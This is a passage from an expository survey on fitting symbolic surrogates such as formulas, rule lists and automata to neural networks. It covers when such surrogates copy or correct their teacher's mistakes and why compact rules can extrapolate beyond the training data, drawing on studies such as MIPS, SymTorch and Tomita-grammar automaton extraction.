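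The change of coordinates greatly changed some programs. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without the coordinate change updates five variables using constants such as 198 and 483, while the one extracted with it stores the last five numbers and adds them. The choice of features therefore matters inside a network as well as at its inputs.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, or 52%. Most of the 30 failures had short programs too. It solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, and the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes:

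- Noise in the network's states put wrong integers in a few entries of the lookup table. The formula search accepts only exact matches, so a few bad entries were enough to stop it. A search that tolerated exceptions might have filtered them out, as a short rule filters a teacher's scattered mistakes.
- Some networks did not work in discrete steps. For tasks such as finding the most common number so far, they stored information in continuous quantities, which clusters of states can't represent.

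The second cause concerns the teacher. A surrogate that uses only the teacher's answers needs a language that fits the target, but a method that translates the teacher's internals also needs one that fits how the teacher computes. Huang and colleagues recovered a majority program from small transformers. In their version of RASP, a program can average over all positions in the input, so it can compute the share of 1s in a single step. Their method failed on transformers that did not generalise to inputs longer than those in training. They suggest that these transformers use more entangled mechanisms, although the method may have missed a short program.

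Michaud and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4 Turbo to write programs from example inputs and outputs, which is a kind of label-trained baseline. It solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS did not, while MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo belonged to OpenAI's latest generation of models in January 2024, and current models would probably do better. The result still shows that a compact program can be hard to extract from a network but easy to write from examples, or the reverse.

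### Replacing parts of a network with formulas

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) fits formulas to parts of a network instead of the whole. The software records the inputs and outputs of a chosen part, searches for formulas that reproduce the relationship between them, and can replace the part with one of those formulas. Users can then train the rest of the network further with the formula in place.

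In one experiment, networks learned to predict the accelerations of particles that attract or repel one another. One part of each network computes a "message" for every pair of particles, and another turns the summed messages into an acceleration. If the first part has learned physics, its messages should follow the force law. Tan and colleagues simulated four force laws and, for each law, fitted one formula to each of two numbers from the messages, giving eight formulas per type of network.

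When each message could contain 100 numbers, the search found the right form for only four of the eight, even counting partial matches. When messages contained only two numbers, one for each dimension of the particles' space, it found all eight. The networks restricted to two numbers were about as accurate as the others on three of the four laws and more accurate on the fourth. So two teachers can predict about equally well even when only one has parts with a compact form.

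The researchers also helped the search by choosing its features. They gave it the distance r and the differences between the particles' coordinates, rather than the coordinates themselves. The search could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials and logarithms, but not square roots, so without r it could hardly have expressed these laws. Tan and colleagues report that searching the raw data without a network fails. With N candidates for the force and N for how forces combine, a direct search has to consider N² pairs, whereas searching the network's parts separately reduces this to 2N candidates.

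The clearest gain in accuracy came from the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations in which tiny differences grow quickly. Tan and colleagues trained a network on ten-dimensional measurements of a single trajectory, then replaced the network's middle part with three formulas. On later points of the same trajectory, this raised the mean squared error from 8.2 to 15.7, and retraining the outer layers brought it down to 12.7. But on 200 trajectories with random starting points, both versions with formulas had much lower error than the original network.

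The formula language suited the target, because it allowed only sums and products and the Lorenz equations contain nothing else. Even so, the search did not recover the true equations. These multiply at most two variables together in any linear coordinates the network might have used, but two of the three formulas contain small terms that multiply three. Those terms probably come from the network's errors or from the search. A surrogate can therefore generalise better than its teacher without being the true rule.

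Language models are a different case, because nobody expects one of their layers to have a compact form. Tan and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 28 layers, starting with the layers that mattered least. They compressed each block's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8, then fitted formulas to compute the 8 from the 32. The table shows the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from a baseline of about 10.8. "Compressed" means that the original block still ran, but on compressed inputs and outputs.

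| Layers changed | Formulas | Compressed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Replacing blocks with formulas always worked better than skipping them, and replacing four layers made the model about 10% faster. But for a single layer, the formula avoided only about a fifth of the damage from skipping the block. The model could do almost as well without that block, so the small loss from replacing it is not evidence that the block computes something simple.

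Tan and colleagues conclude that compression, not the formulas, causes most of the loss, and that the formulas and the compressed originals perform nearly the same at most points. This is true when up to three layers are replaced. When more are replaced, the formulas do clearly better, perhaps because they respond less strongly to the unusual inputs that earlier replacements produce.

Compressing the second layer raised perplexity by 4.8, while replacing it with formulas raised perplexity by almost 2,000. The search found no adequate formula using sums, products, reciprocals, sines and exponentials of 32 inputs. A different set of operations or inputs might work, so the failure doesn't prove that the layer has no compact form.

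### Judging the fit when nobody knows the target

How quickly fidelity improves as the surrogate grows is one sign of whether its language fits the target. For one of the particle laws, Tan and colleagues list the best formula at each size, counted in symbols and operations. The error hardly changes from size 1 (0.089) to size 10 (0.084). It then falls to 0.051 at size 14 and 0.013 at size 18, where the correct form appears, and stays at 0.013 at size 20. A steep fall in error followed by a plateau suggests that the language can state the relationship compactly. If fidelity keeps rising slowly as rules are added, the surrogate is more likely approximating the relationship in the wrong language or copying exceptions.

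Accuracy on held-out labels helps separate these two explanations. In the sixteen-case example, fidelity rises from 14/16 to 16/16 as the language grows beyond the eleven rules, while accuracy falls from 16/16 to 14/16. If fidelity and accuracy both keep rising, the added rules probably capture part of the target.

A flat curve doesn't prove that no compact rule exists, because a tree fitted to a parity rule stays near 50% until it is almost complete. The curve can also level off at a rule other than the true one. For example, "A and C" matched Teacher 2 on 15 of the 16 settings but was less accurate than the teacher.

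The researcher also has to choose a point on the curve. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the answers of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on four arithmetic tasks. For addition, multiplication and temperature conversion, the correct formula was among the candidates, but their selection rule chose a different one that also fitted some of the model's errors. That formula might be useful for studying the model, but it would not be the one to choose for recovering the arithmetic.

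Another test is to retrain the teacher several times, from different random starting weights or on different data samples, and fit a surrogate to each version. When the surrogate's language lacks the target, small changes in the teacher's mistakes can decide which poor substitute fits best. In the sixteen-case example, no pair of teacher mistakes makes a rival the outright winner in the eleven-rule language. In the language of single features and "always false", 66 of the 120 possible pairs produce a single winner, split evenly among "A", "B" and "always false".

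Stability is limited evidence, because networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistakes. If the pool has few records of pensioners on Mondays, every retrained network may overcharge them, and every surrogate in a wide enough language will then include the same false exception. Instability doesn't always indicate a bad fit either. Two rule lists can be worded differently and give the same answers, so it is better to compare their answers on many inputs than their wording.

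Comparing several languages gives a third kind of evidence. In the comparison by Geng and colleagues, accuracy on XOR ranged from 52.6% to 96.7%, and the best method needed fewer than four rules on average. On MAGIC, methods using 6 to 392 rules all scored between 82.8% and 84.6%. When one language produces much shorter and more accurate surrogates than the others, it probably matches the form of the target. When all perform about equally, either no compact rule exists or none of the languages has the right features, and the scores alone don't show which. A researcher who tries many languages also needs to test the winner on fresh cases, since it may have done best by luck.

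Such comparisons test the search methods along with the languages, as C5.0's failure on XOR shows. To check the search separately, a researcher can label the same inputs with an invented rule of the suspected form and size, and run the search on those labels. If the search can't find that rule, its failure on the teacher's outputs is no reason to reject the language.

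## Are the network's mistakes scattered, or do they follow a rule of their own?

A surrogate recovers the target instead of a rival rule only if the network is right on more than half of the cases where the two rules differ. Whether it meets this condition depends on where its mistakes fall. On logical tasks, some networks make mistakes that follow a short rule, while others make irregular mistakes that a small surrogate does not reproduce.

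### Cases missing from the training data

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on logical tasks after removing every input of a certain kind, then examined how the networks answered on the missing inputs. The paper represents a true feature as 1 and a false one as −1. Any function of the features can then be written as a weighted sum of products of features, and its degree is the number of features in the longest product.

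One task had 15 input features, but only two, A and B, mattered. The correct answer was 1 if A and B were equal and −1 if they differed, which is the product A × B (the XOR task with the answers swapped). The training data contained every input except those where A and B were both false. The simpler formula A + B − 1 also fits these data perfectly.

| A | B | Target: A × B | A + B − 1 | In the training data? |
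|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | No |

Averaged over ten runs, the function a transformer learned was very close to A + B − 1. If a positive output counts as "yes", this network outputs "yes" only when A and B are both true, so it has learned "A and B" instead of the correct rule, "A equals B". The two rules differ only when A and B are both false, which is a quarter of all inputs, and the network is wrong on all of them. A surrogate that can use either rule will therefore end up with "A and B" if it is fitted to the network's outputs on all inputs, and it will be 75% accurate, the same as the network.

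Abbe and colleagues prove that some simple kinds of network learn the lowest-degree function that fits the training data, and their experiments suggest that transformers usually do too. In another of their examples, the target is the majority vote of three people, and the training data contain no case where voters 1 and 2 both vote no. The lowest-degree function then amounts to "voter 3 votes yes, or voters 1 and 2 both do". This rule is also short, and it is wrong only when voter 3 alone votes yes.

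*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-degree function ignores any feature that never varies in training. If the pool's records covered only weekdays, a network that learned this function would predict free entry for everyone over 65 at weekends too, and so would a tree fitted to the network.

The rival rule can be much simpler than the true one. Abbe and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on the parity of 15 features, using only inputs with a limited number of false features. The lower the limit, the less weight the network gave to the true parity function. With a limit of six, the lowest-degree formula that fits the training data gives a positive output for every input with more than six false features. A network that followed this formula exactly would be right on about 61% of all inputs, but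 the rule "always yes" would match its answers on 89%. Fitting a surrogate to that network would therefore favor "always yes" over the parity rule, even if the surrogate could express both.

Ordinary networks with four hidden layers followed the pattern less closely, learning a mixture of the true function and the lowest-degree one. In the task with A and B, such a mixture gives the right answer on the missing inputs only if the true function has more than three quarters of the weight.

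The threshold is one half when the target is A × B and one of the two features is always true in training. Abbe and colleagues tested this task on transformers with causal attention, where each position in the input can use only earlier positions. They tried eight placements of the features, each with and without positional information. The true function's average weight exceeded one half in only one of the 16 settings, where it was 0.55. Transformers also came close to the true function in one task with no irrelevant features, but this effect faded quickly with added irrelevant features.

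The pattern may not hold for features with more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) found in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* that transformers may not learn the lowest-degree function when such features are coded as integers. The transformers' mistakes on cases missing from the training data could still follow a rule, but we couldn't use degree to predict which one.

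### Shortcuts in place of deduction

Networks can also make systematic mistakes when the training data cover every kind of case. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on small deduction problems. Each problem lists some facts about a person, such as "Alice is happy", and some rules, such as "if happy and cautious, then sad". The task is to determine whether a further statement follows. The adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules.

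The target here is forward chaining, a short procedure that starts with the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions hold, and repeats that step until nothing new appears. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand to show that it is large enough to carry out this procedure. The resulting model solved every problem that needed ten steps or fewer.

They then trained BERT on examples from two random generators. The first, which they call rule-priority, draws facts and rules and works out which statements follow. The second, label-priority, decides which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every possible problem, but with different frequencies. The table shows accuracy by the number of reasoning steps. For the "balanced" data, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the rule-priority problems so that in nearly all of them the number of rules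 gave no clue to the answer.

| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
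| Rule-priority, balanced | Label-priority | 99.6% | 99.6% | 93.1% | 68.1% |

Training on both kinds of problem didn't solve this. The model scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2% on label-priority problems that the researchers had altered slightly to allow more alternative proofs.

Some of the network's mistakes seem to come from using the number of rules in a problem as a clue to the answer. A statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules. In the rule-priority data, the answer was "yes" for 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. The model trained on these data was wrong on 11.7% of balanced six-step problems, while the model trained on balanced data was wrong on 5.6%. Relying on the number of rules may therefore explain about half of the first model's mistakes on those problems.

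The shortcut influenced BERT's answers without replacing deduction altogether. On rule-priority problems, BERT was wrong only 1.4% of the time, averaged over all numbers of steps, and counting rules would do far worse. If the rule language included forward chaining, a surrogate fitted to these answers would almost certainly learn that rather than "answer yes if there are many rules".

The six-step label-priority problems are harder to judge, because an accuracy of 57.3% is compatible with either kind of mistake. The rival rule "answer yes if the statement follows within five steps" differs from the target only on statements that need six. If half of the six-step problems have the answer "yes" and BERT is right on all the "no" problems, it must be right on only about 15% of the "yes" problems, and the surrogate would learn the five-step rule. If BERT's mistakes were instead mostly false "yes"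 answers, the full procedure would fit better. Zhang and colleagues don't break down the accuracy by answer, so their results don't show which rule the surrogate would learn. They also fine-tuned one fairly small model for a single task, so their figures are not evidence about how current language models make mistakes.

### Faults behind perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues found many mistakes in recurrent networks that ordinary testing had missed. Their method builds on L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L* groups strings by whether the network accepts or rejects their continuations. If the network accepts strings with an even number of 1s, adding the same symbols to "11" and to the empty string always gives the same result, so both strings lead to the same state of the automaton. Adding those symbols to "1" gives the opposite result, so "1" needs a second state. Once every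 known string has a state and every next symbol leads to a known state, L* proposes an automaton.

Next, Weiss and colleagues look for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. They divide the network's internal states into regions, starting with a single region, and trace strings through the regions and the automaton in parallel. Suppose two strings end in the same region but in different states of the automaton. Then there must be some continuation that, added to both strings, leads the automaton to accept one and reject the other. The researchers run the network on both extended strings. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either string, that string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to revise the automaton. If the network agrees with the automaton on both, the region was too coarse, and the researchers split it. The automaton therefore gains a new state only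 when the network's answer on some string requires it.

Weiss and colleagues tested this method on simple languages. They trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata with five or ten states, and the method recovered the original automaton exactly in 36 cases. They also used seven standard test languages, known as the Tomita grammars, and recovered all seven in under two seconds each. One of these seven networks, trained to accept strings in which the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of three, scored 99.94% on held-out strings. The automaton extracted from it was the true rule, so it corrected the network's remaining mistakes. This is a clear case of a symbolic surrogate outperforming its teacher on a logical target, though the gain is only 0.06 percentage points.

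On other tasks, networks with 100% accuracy on both training and test data still had faults. The table shows three of them. Each test set had 2,000 strings, and each extraction ran for about 400 seconds.

| Task | Training strings | A string the network wrongly accepted | States in the last automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 25.net | 134 |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters between them | 20,000 | aca11 | 118 |
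| Lists in square brackets | 20,000 | [S, | 441 |

In the digit task, L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds. The search then took another 85 seconds to find "aca11", which the network accepts even though it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. L* added states to reproduce such mistakes, and the automaton grew from seven states to 118. The larger automaton described the network more faithfully but no longer matched the true rule, which the researchers would have had if they had stopped after ten seconds.

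The mistakes in this task look scattered. The network wrongly accepted "blw11", "drxr11" and "pgl11" but correctly rejected "dnm11", "brdb11" and "hu11". No short rule obviously separates the two groups, so a surrogate limited to about seven states would have to leave out most of these mistakes. However, these strings are not a random sample, because the method searches for strings that contradict the current automaton. It would miss a regular mistake that the automaton already reproduces.

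Stopping early does not reliably produce the correct rule. In the list task, an early automaton was nearly right but accepted lists that ended with a comma before the closing bracket. For email addresses, the 134-state automaton did not recover the rule, and it agreed with the network on the training strings little more often than chance.

The method of searching for disagreements also affects how many of the network's mistakes the surrogate copies. When Weiss and colleagues replaced their search with random strings, they found no faults in the email network in 400 seconds. Similarly, for a network that checks whether brackets are balanced, their search found an unbalanced string that the network accepts, while random sampling did not. Missing this mistake did not make the automaton from random sampling better. It matched the network on only 87% of the training strings, against 99.98% for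 the automaton from their search, because it could handle brackets nested only two deep.

### How many mistakes a student inherits

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) directly measures how many mistakes pass from a teacher to the model trained on its answers. The task comes from particle physics and is to recognise jets (sprays of particles) that come from a top quark. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar distilled six large teachers into five small neural networks, called students, and also trained each student without a teacher. Because the students are not rules, and nobody knows a short rule for the task, the results show how imitation passes on mistakes but not what a rule language would filter out.

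The researchers set every network to accept half of the top-quark jets and counted the other jets it wrongly accepted. The table shows these mistakes for one student, a small transformer, with its weakest and strongest teachers, split by whether the teacher gets the jet right.

| Teacher | Teacher right: student trained alone | Teacher right: distilled student | Teacher wrong: student trained alone | Teacher wrong: distilled student |
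|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (ParT) | 185 | 87 | 329 | 372 |
| Strongest (ParT, pretrained) | 303 | 100 | 211 | 235 |

With the strongest teacher, the student made 24 more of the teacher's mistakes than it did when trained alone, but 203 fewer mistakes on jets that the teacher got right, so its total fell from 514 to 335. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes but made fewer mistakes overall.

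A student can share a mistake with its teacher without having inherited it. The small transformer made 211 of its strongest teacher's mistakes when trained alone, probably because some jets are hard for any network trained on such data. It made 235 after distillation, so probably not all of those were inherited. But students did inherit some mistakes. When two teachers disagreed about a jet that didn't come from a top quark, students were more likely to accept it as a top jet if their own teacher had.

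A student can also outperform its teacher. The weakest teacher wrongly accepted about 510 jets. The small transformer distilled from it repeated 372 of these mistakes and made 87 others, for a total of 459. The same student did slightly worse than its teacher when distilled from the strongest one, which made about 310 mistakes.

These students learned from the true labels as well as from their teachers, with the labels given a weight of 30% in training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the students' lead over weak teachers partly to these labels. A surrogate fitted only to a teacher's answers lacks this correction, so it could inherit more of the teacher's mistakes.

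The smallest transformer, with about 1,200 parameters, gained nothing from any of the three teachers. Even training with the strongest teacher brought it no closer to that teacher's answers than training alone did. Its small size limited it, much as a rule language that is too narrow limits a surrogate.

### When a surrogate cleans and when it copies

The cause of a network's mistakes helps predict whether a surrogate will remove them. *Noisy labels* usually do the least harm if the errors are random. In the earlier example with 20% of labels wrong, a rival that differed from the target on five training records had a 6% chance of fitting them better than the target did. For a rival that differed on 25 records, the chance was about one in 2,700. Random noise is therefore mainly a problem for the parts of a rule that apply to few records, such as a special price for a small group.

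A network can average out errors in its training labels only if it has not memorised those labels. If it has memorised them, its answers on the training records are the recorded labels, errors included, so fitting a surrogate to those answers is the same as fitting it to the labels.

Errors in the labels can also follow a rule. If a cashier at the pool wrongly recorded pensioners as paying every time they came on a Monday, the rule "over 65, on any weekday except Monday" would fit the labels better than the true rule. More records from the same cashier would strengthen the evidence for the wrong rule. A surrogate could avoid that rule only if its language could not single out Mondays.

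*Biased samples* are more dangerous when they leave out a whole group of cases. Several rules then fit the data equally well, and the network's answers for the missing group can all be wrong. A surrogate fitted to the network on all inputs copies these answers if its language can express them. If it is fitted only on the training inputs, several rules tie and the complexity penalty decides between them. In the task with A and B, this penalty would also favour the wrong rule, because "A and B" is shorter than "(A and B) or (not A and not B)". Learning a rule directly from the labels leaves the same tie. Choosing the correct rule requires either a few labels from the missing group or prior knowledge of the rule's form.

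*Shortcut features* can make the wrong rule look almost perfect. Suppose 95% of the pool's visitors over 65 show a pensioner's card, nobody else does, and the network uses the card instead of age. Its rule, "card and weekday", differs from the true rule, "over 65 and weekday", only for the 5% of older weekday visitors without a card, all of whom it gets wrong. A surrogate that can use the card will copy this mistake. If the researcher leaves the card out of the rule language, "over 65 and weekday" becomes the closest available rule, and the surrogate corrects the network.

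This remedy requires the researcher to suspect the card, and it fails if another recorded feature, such as a discount code, is just as good a substitute. Removing shortcuts from the training data is also hard. Zhang and colleagues found that in their deduction problems, one combination of the number of facts, the number of rules and the average rule length predicted the answer with 99.1% accuracy. To balance the answers for that combination alone, they would have had to generate at least 56 times as many problems.

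## Does the advantage appear only outside the training data?

Some of the surrogates described above were less accurate than their teachers on familiar cases but more accurate on unfamiliar ones. The distilled rules in the 2026 NeuroRule study were more accurate on patients with extreme measurements, and SymTorch's formulas were more accurate on new trajectories of the Lorenz system. There are exceptions. Weiss and colleagues, for example, used an automaton to correct a network on ordinary held-out strings. But the pattern makes sense, because a well-trained network makes few mistakes on cases like its training examples, which leaves a surrogate little to correct. On other cases, the network's answers depend on how its fitted function happens to extrapolate, and a compact rule may extrapolate better.

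### Why a compact rule can keep working

A network of rectified linear units that predicts a number from a single input produces a chain of straight segments. Training places the bends where the data curves, and beyond the last bend the network continues in a straight line. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Exactness at Inference* with small networks trained on x² for x between −3 and 3. The slope of x² near x = 3 is about 6, so a network that fits well there continues as roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 it gives 171 instead of 900.

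More data from the same range doesn't solve the problem outside it. When Rocha and colleagues increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error of a 12-unit network inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the network's bends moved to better places. Outside the range, there are no data to place the bends. The formula x² doesn't rely on bends, so it is as accurate at 30 as at 2.

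A network that extrapolates in a straight line can still get a yes-or-no threshold rule right. Suppose the pool's network grants free entry when its output is positive, and the oldest visitor in the records was 90. If the output rises with age after 65, a 105-year-old also gets in free. If it slopes slightly downwards between 80 and 90, where records are few, it eventually falls below zero, and if that happens before 105, the 105-year-old has to pay. The rule "over 65" gives free entry at every age above 65, including ages outside the records.

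With strings, the unfamiliar cases are usually longer ones. An automaton with five states that reads 0s and 1s has only ten transitions, and strings of 15 symbols are long enough to use them all. If all ten are right, and so is the choice of accepting states, the automaton is right for strings of any length. A recurrent network also repeats one step, but its internal state consists of continuous numbers, so small errors can build up. Rocha and colleagues derive a bound on this. In a simplified form, if each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the error after n steps is at most

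ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

With ε = 0.0001 and L = 1.5, the bound is about 0.09 after 15 steps and 38 after 30. Such a network could classify every string of 15 symbols correctly and fail on strings twice as long. If L is 0.5 instead, the error never exceeds 0.0002, so a network that pulls its state back towards a few fixed values at every step can be as reliable on long strings as an automaton.

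### A formula for dark matter

The best-known example of a surrogate that did better outside the training data comes from cosmology. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used a simulation of dark matter, which gathers in clumps called halos. The task was to predict a halo's overdensity δ, the excess density at its location as a fraction of the average, from its own properties and the positions, velocities and masses of nearby halos.

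The teacher was a graph network that passed messages between nearby halos, like the networks in SymTorch's particle experiments. A penalty during training left only one informative number in each message. Cranmer and colleagues then searched for two formulas, one for the messages and one for the step from their sum to the prediction, and combined them:

predicted δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

e = sum over nearby halos of (C₄ + mass) / (C₅ + (C₆ × distance)^C₇)

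Here M is the halo's own mass and C₁ to C₇ are constants. On the full set of 215,854 halos, the formula had an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

The formula was tested outside the training data by removing every halo with δ above 1, a fifth of the total, and repeating the whole procedure. The search found a formula of the same form. The table gives the average absolute errors.

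| Model | Training halos | Held-out halos (δ above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error more than doubled outside the training data, while the formula's rose by a tenth. The formula was worse on the training halos, though, and these are four fifths of the total. Averaged over all halos, the error is 0.079 for the network and 0.083 for the formula. The formula wins overall only if more than about a quarter of the cases come from outside the training region. (The comparison on familiar halos probably favours the network, because it uses the same halos that the network was trained on.)

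The formula imitates the network only in its form. After extracting it, Cranmer and colleagues refitted its constants to the true densities of the training halos, to remove errors that had accumulated over the successive fits. Without knowing the formula's error before refitting, one can't tell how much of the gain came from its form and how much from the refitted constants. The test also compares the formula only with the network, so it doesn't show how well a formula found without the network would have done. Like Tan and colleagues, Cranmer and colleagues argue that a direct search would have too many combinations to try.

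The choice of held-out halos may have made the task especially hard for the network. Cranmer and colleagues selected them by δ, the quantity to be predicted, so the training data contained no values above 1. Near that limit, the training data included only halos whose density was low for their surroundings, which would pull a flexible model's predictions down. The formula was fitted to the same biased data, but its seven constants had to fit all the halos at once, so it could adapt less to the bias.

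### Automata that outperform recurrent networks

In the dark-matter example, nobody knows the exact formula. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison with known rules, the seven Tomita grammars. They trained recurrent networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols and tested them on 100,000 strings of 200 symbols. The networks were second-order, meaning each step multiplies the internal state by the current symbol instead of adding the two. The weights can then work like an automaton's table, with an entry for each pair of state and symbol.

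Wang and colleagues extracted an automaton by grouping the network's internal states into clusters, keeping only the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol, and then merging redundant states. The table shows accuracy for three grammars at different stages of training. Grammar 3 requires an even-length run of 0s after every odd-length run of 1s, grammar 4 forbids "000", and grammar 5 requires an even number of each symbol.

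| Grammar | Passes through training data | Network, short strings | Network, 200 symbols | Automaton, 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 70 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 30 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 40 | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 750 | 44% | 45% | 67% |
| 5 | 800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Wang and colleagues label these figures as errors, but their discussion treats 1.0 as perfect accuracy.)

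On grammar 3, a correct automaton was available after ten passes, when the network still failed on most long strings. On grammar 4, the network did not learn to handle long strings in the training time shown. Almost every random string of 200 symbols contains "000", so an accuracy of 1% means the network accepted nearly all the strings it should have rejected. As soon as "000" occurs, a correct automaton enters a state it can't leave. In a string of 15 symbols, the network must keep a trace of "000" for at most 12 more symbols, and in longer strings that trace probably fades.

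These gains came from correct automata, but Wang and colleagues also found that an incorrect automaton can outperform the network it was extracted from. They trained networks with only nine hidden units on grammars 3 and 4. The networks classified all the short test strings correctly, while the extracted automata scored 93% and 98%. On strings of 20 to 200 symbols, the automata outperformed the networks, which made more errors as length increased while the automata made fewer.

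This result is weaker than it looks, because the tests kept the natural proportion of acceptable strings. For grammar 4, about 32% of 15-symbol strings are acceptable, compared with about 2% of 50-symbol strings and fewer than one in ten million 200-symbol strings. An automaton that rejected everything would be almost perfectly accurate on the 200-symbol strings. Wang and colleagues attribute the automata's improvement to the growing share of strings that both the wrong and the correct automaton reject. The automata were therefore better than the networks at rejecting long strings, which doesn't require encoding the whole grammar.

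The extracted automata also inherited the mistake of rejecting valid strings of fewer than three symbols, which the training data didn't include. For grammars 3, 4 and 7, they had one or two extra states that enforced this minimum length. A surrogate can thus correct the model it imitates on strings longer than those in training but copy its mistakes on shorter ones.

#### Networks that handle long strings themselves

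Better training can remove the automaton's advantage. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), Merrill and Tsilivis trained simple recurrent networks on the same seven grammars, using strings of 100 symbols. They supplied the correct answer after every symbol, whereas Wang and colleagues supplied it only at the end of each string. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on longer strings, so no surrogate could beat them. The extracted automata were perfect on six grammars and averaged 99.6% agreement with the network on the seventh.

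The type of network matters too. In *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023) trained three types on strings of up to 50 symbols. One was the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains. The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracy across the seven grammars.

| Longest test strings | Transformer | LSTM | Second-order network |
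|---|---|---|---|
| 60 symbols | 30–100% | 99.99–100% | 100% |
| 120 symbols | 0–100% | 98.5–100% | 99.99–100% |
| 200 symbols | 0–72% | 78.5–89.5% | 99.5–100% |
| 400 symbols | 0–50% | 60–80% | 98.5–100% |

All three types of network had scored at least 98.9% on validation strings of the same lengths as in training, so those scores gave little indication of how much they would differ on longer strings. On the longest strings, a correct automaton would beat the LSTM by 20 to 40 points and the second-order network by at most 1.5. Extraction was most reliable where an automaton would improve accuracy least. Mali and colleagues obtained a stable automaton in eight of ten attempts from the second-order network and six of ten from the LSTM.

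Wang and colleagues had also used second-order networks, and theirs often failed at 200 symbols. The longer training strings probably explain part of the difference. As with Towell and Shavlik's rules, the surrogate's advantage depended partly on how well the researchers had trained the teacher.

### Must a model contain the true rule to generalise?

Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises to an input outside its training data only if what it computes there is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is a stronger claim than that compact rules often extrapolate well. The model's parts, and the operations that combine them, must correspond to those of the process, so that the two agree on every admissible input. For x², a program that multiplies x by itself meets this condition, apart from rounding, but a chain of straight segments doesn't, however closely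 it follows the curve between −3 and 3.

Rocha and colleagues connect the straight-line problem to an older one about rules with variables, such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent". A network that represents each person by a list of fitted numbers has no such numbers for members of a new family, so it can't apply the rule to them. The logical rule applies to anyone whose parents are known. They think both failures occur because the network can't represent the process exactly, and that it should succeed when it can. The function |x|, which is two straight lines joined at a corner, tests this. A network of rectified linear units can represent |x| exactly, and if the training range contains the corner, the network extends the function beyond that range with almost no error.

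The condition applies to what a model computes when it makes a prediction, not to how researchers found the model. A surrogate can therefore meet it even if its teacher doesn't. Rocha and colleagues give the example of ∂ILP, in which Evans and Grefenstette train a continuous model, extract a logic program and discard the rest. The training data covered the integers from 0 to 6, but the extracted program works on integers of any size.

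The main experiment by Rocha and colleagues used the function sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and test points at distances of up to 4. An ordinary network had an error of 2.33 on the outer points. A network built from sine units fitted the training data between 6 and 100 times better, but its error on the outer points was still between 1.10 and 1.31. A search through short formulas recovered the function exactly. However, Rocha and colleagues count only 56.3% of the outer points as settled by the training data, because the training data cover only 61% of one period of the sine.

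This is good evidence that a symbolic model can extrapolate where networks fail, but the search used the data directly, with no teacher model. The result supports Rudin's advice to learn the rule from the data at least as much as it supports surrogates. The training data also contained almost no noise, and the list of allowed operations included sine.

#### Objections to the claim

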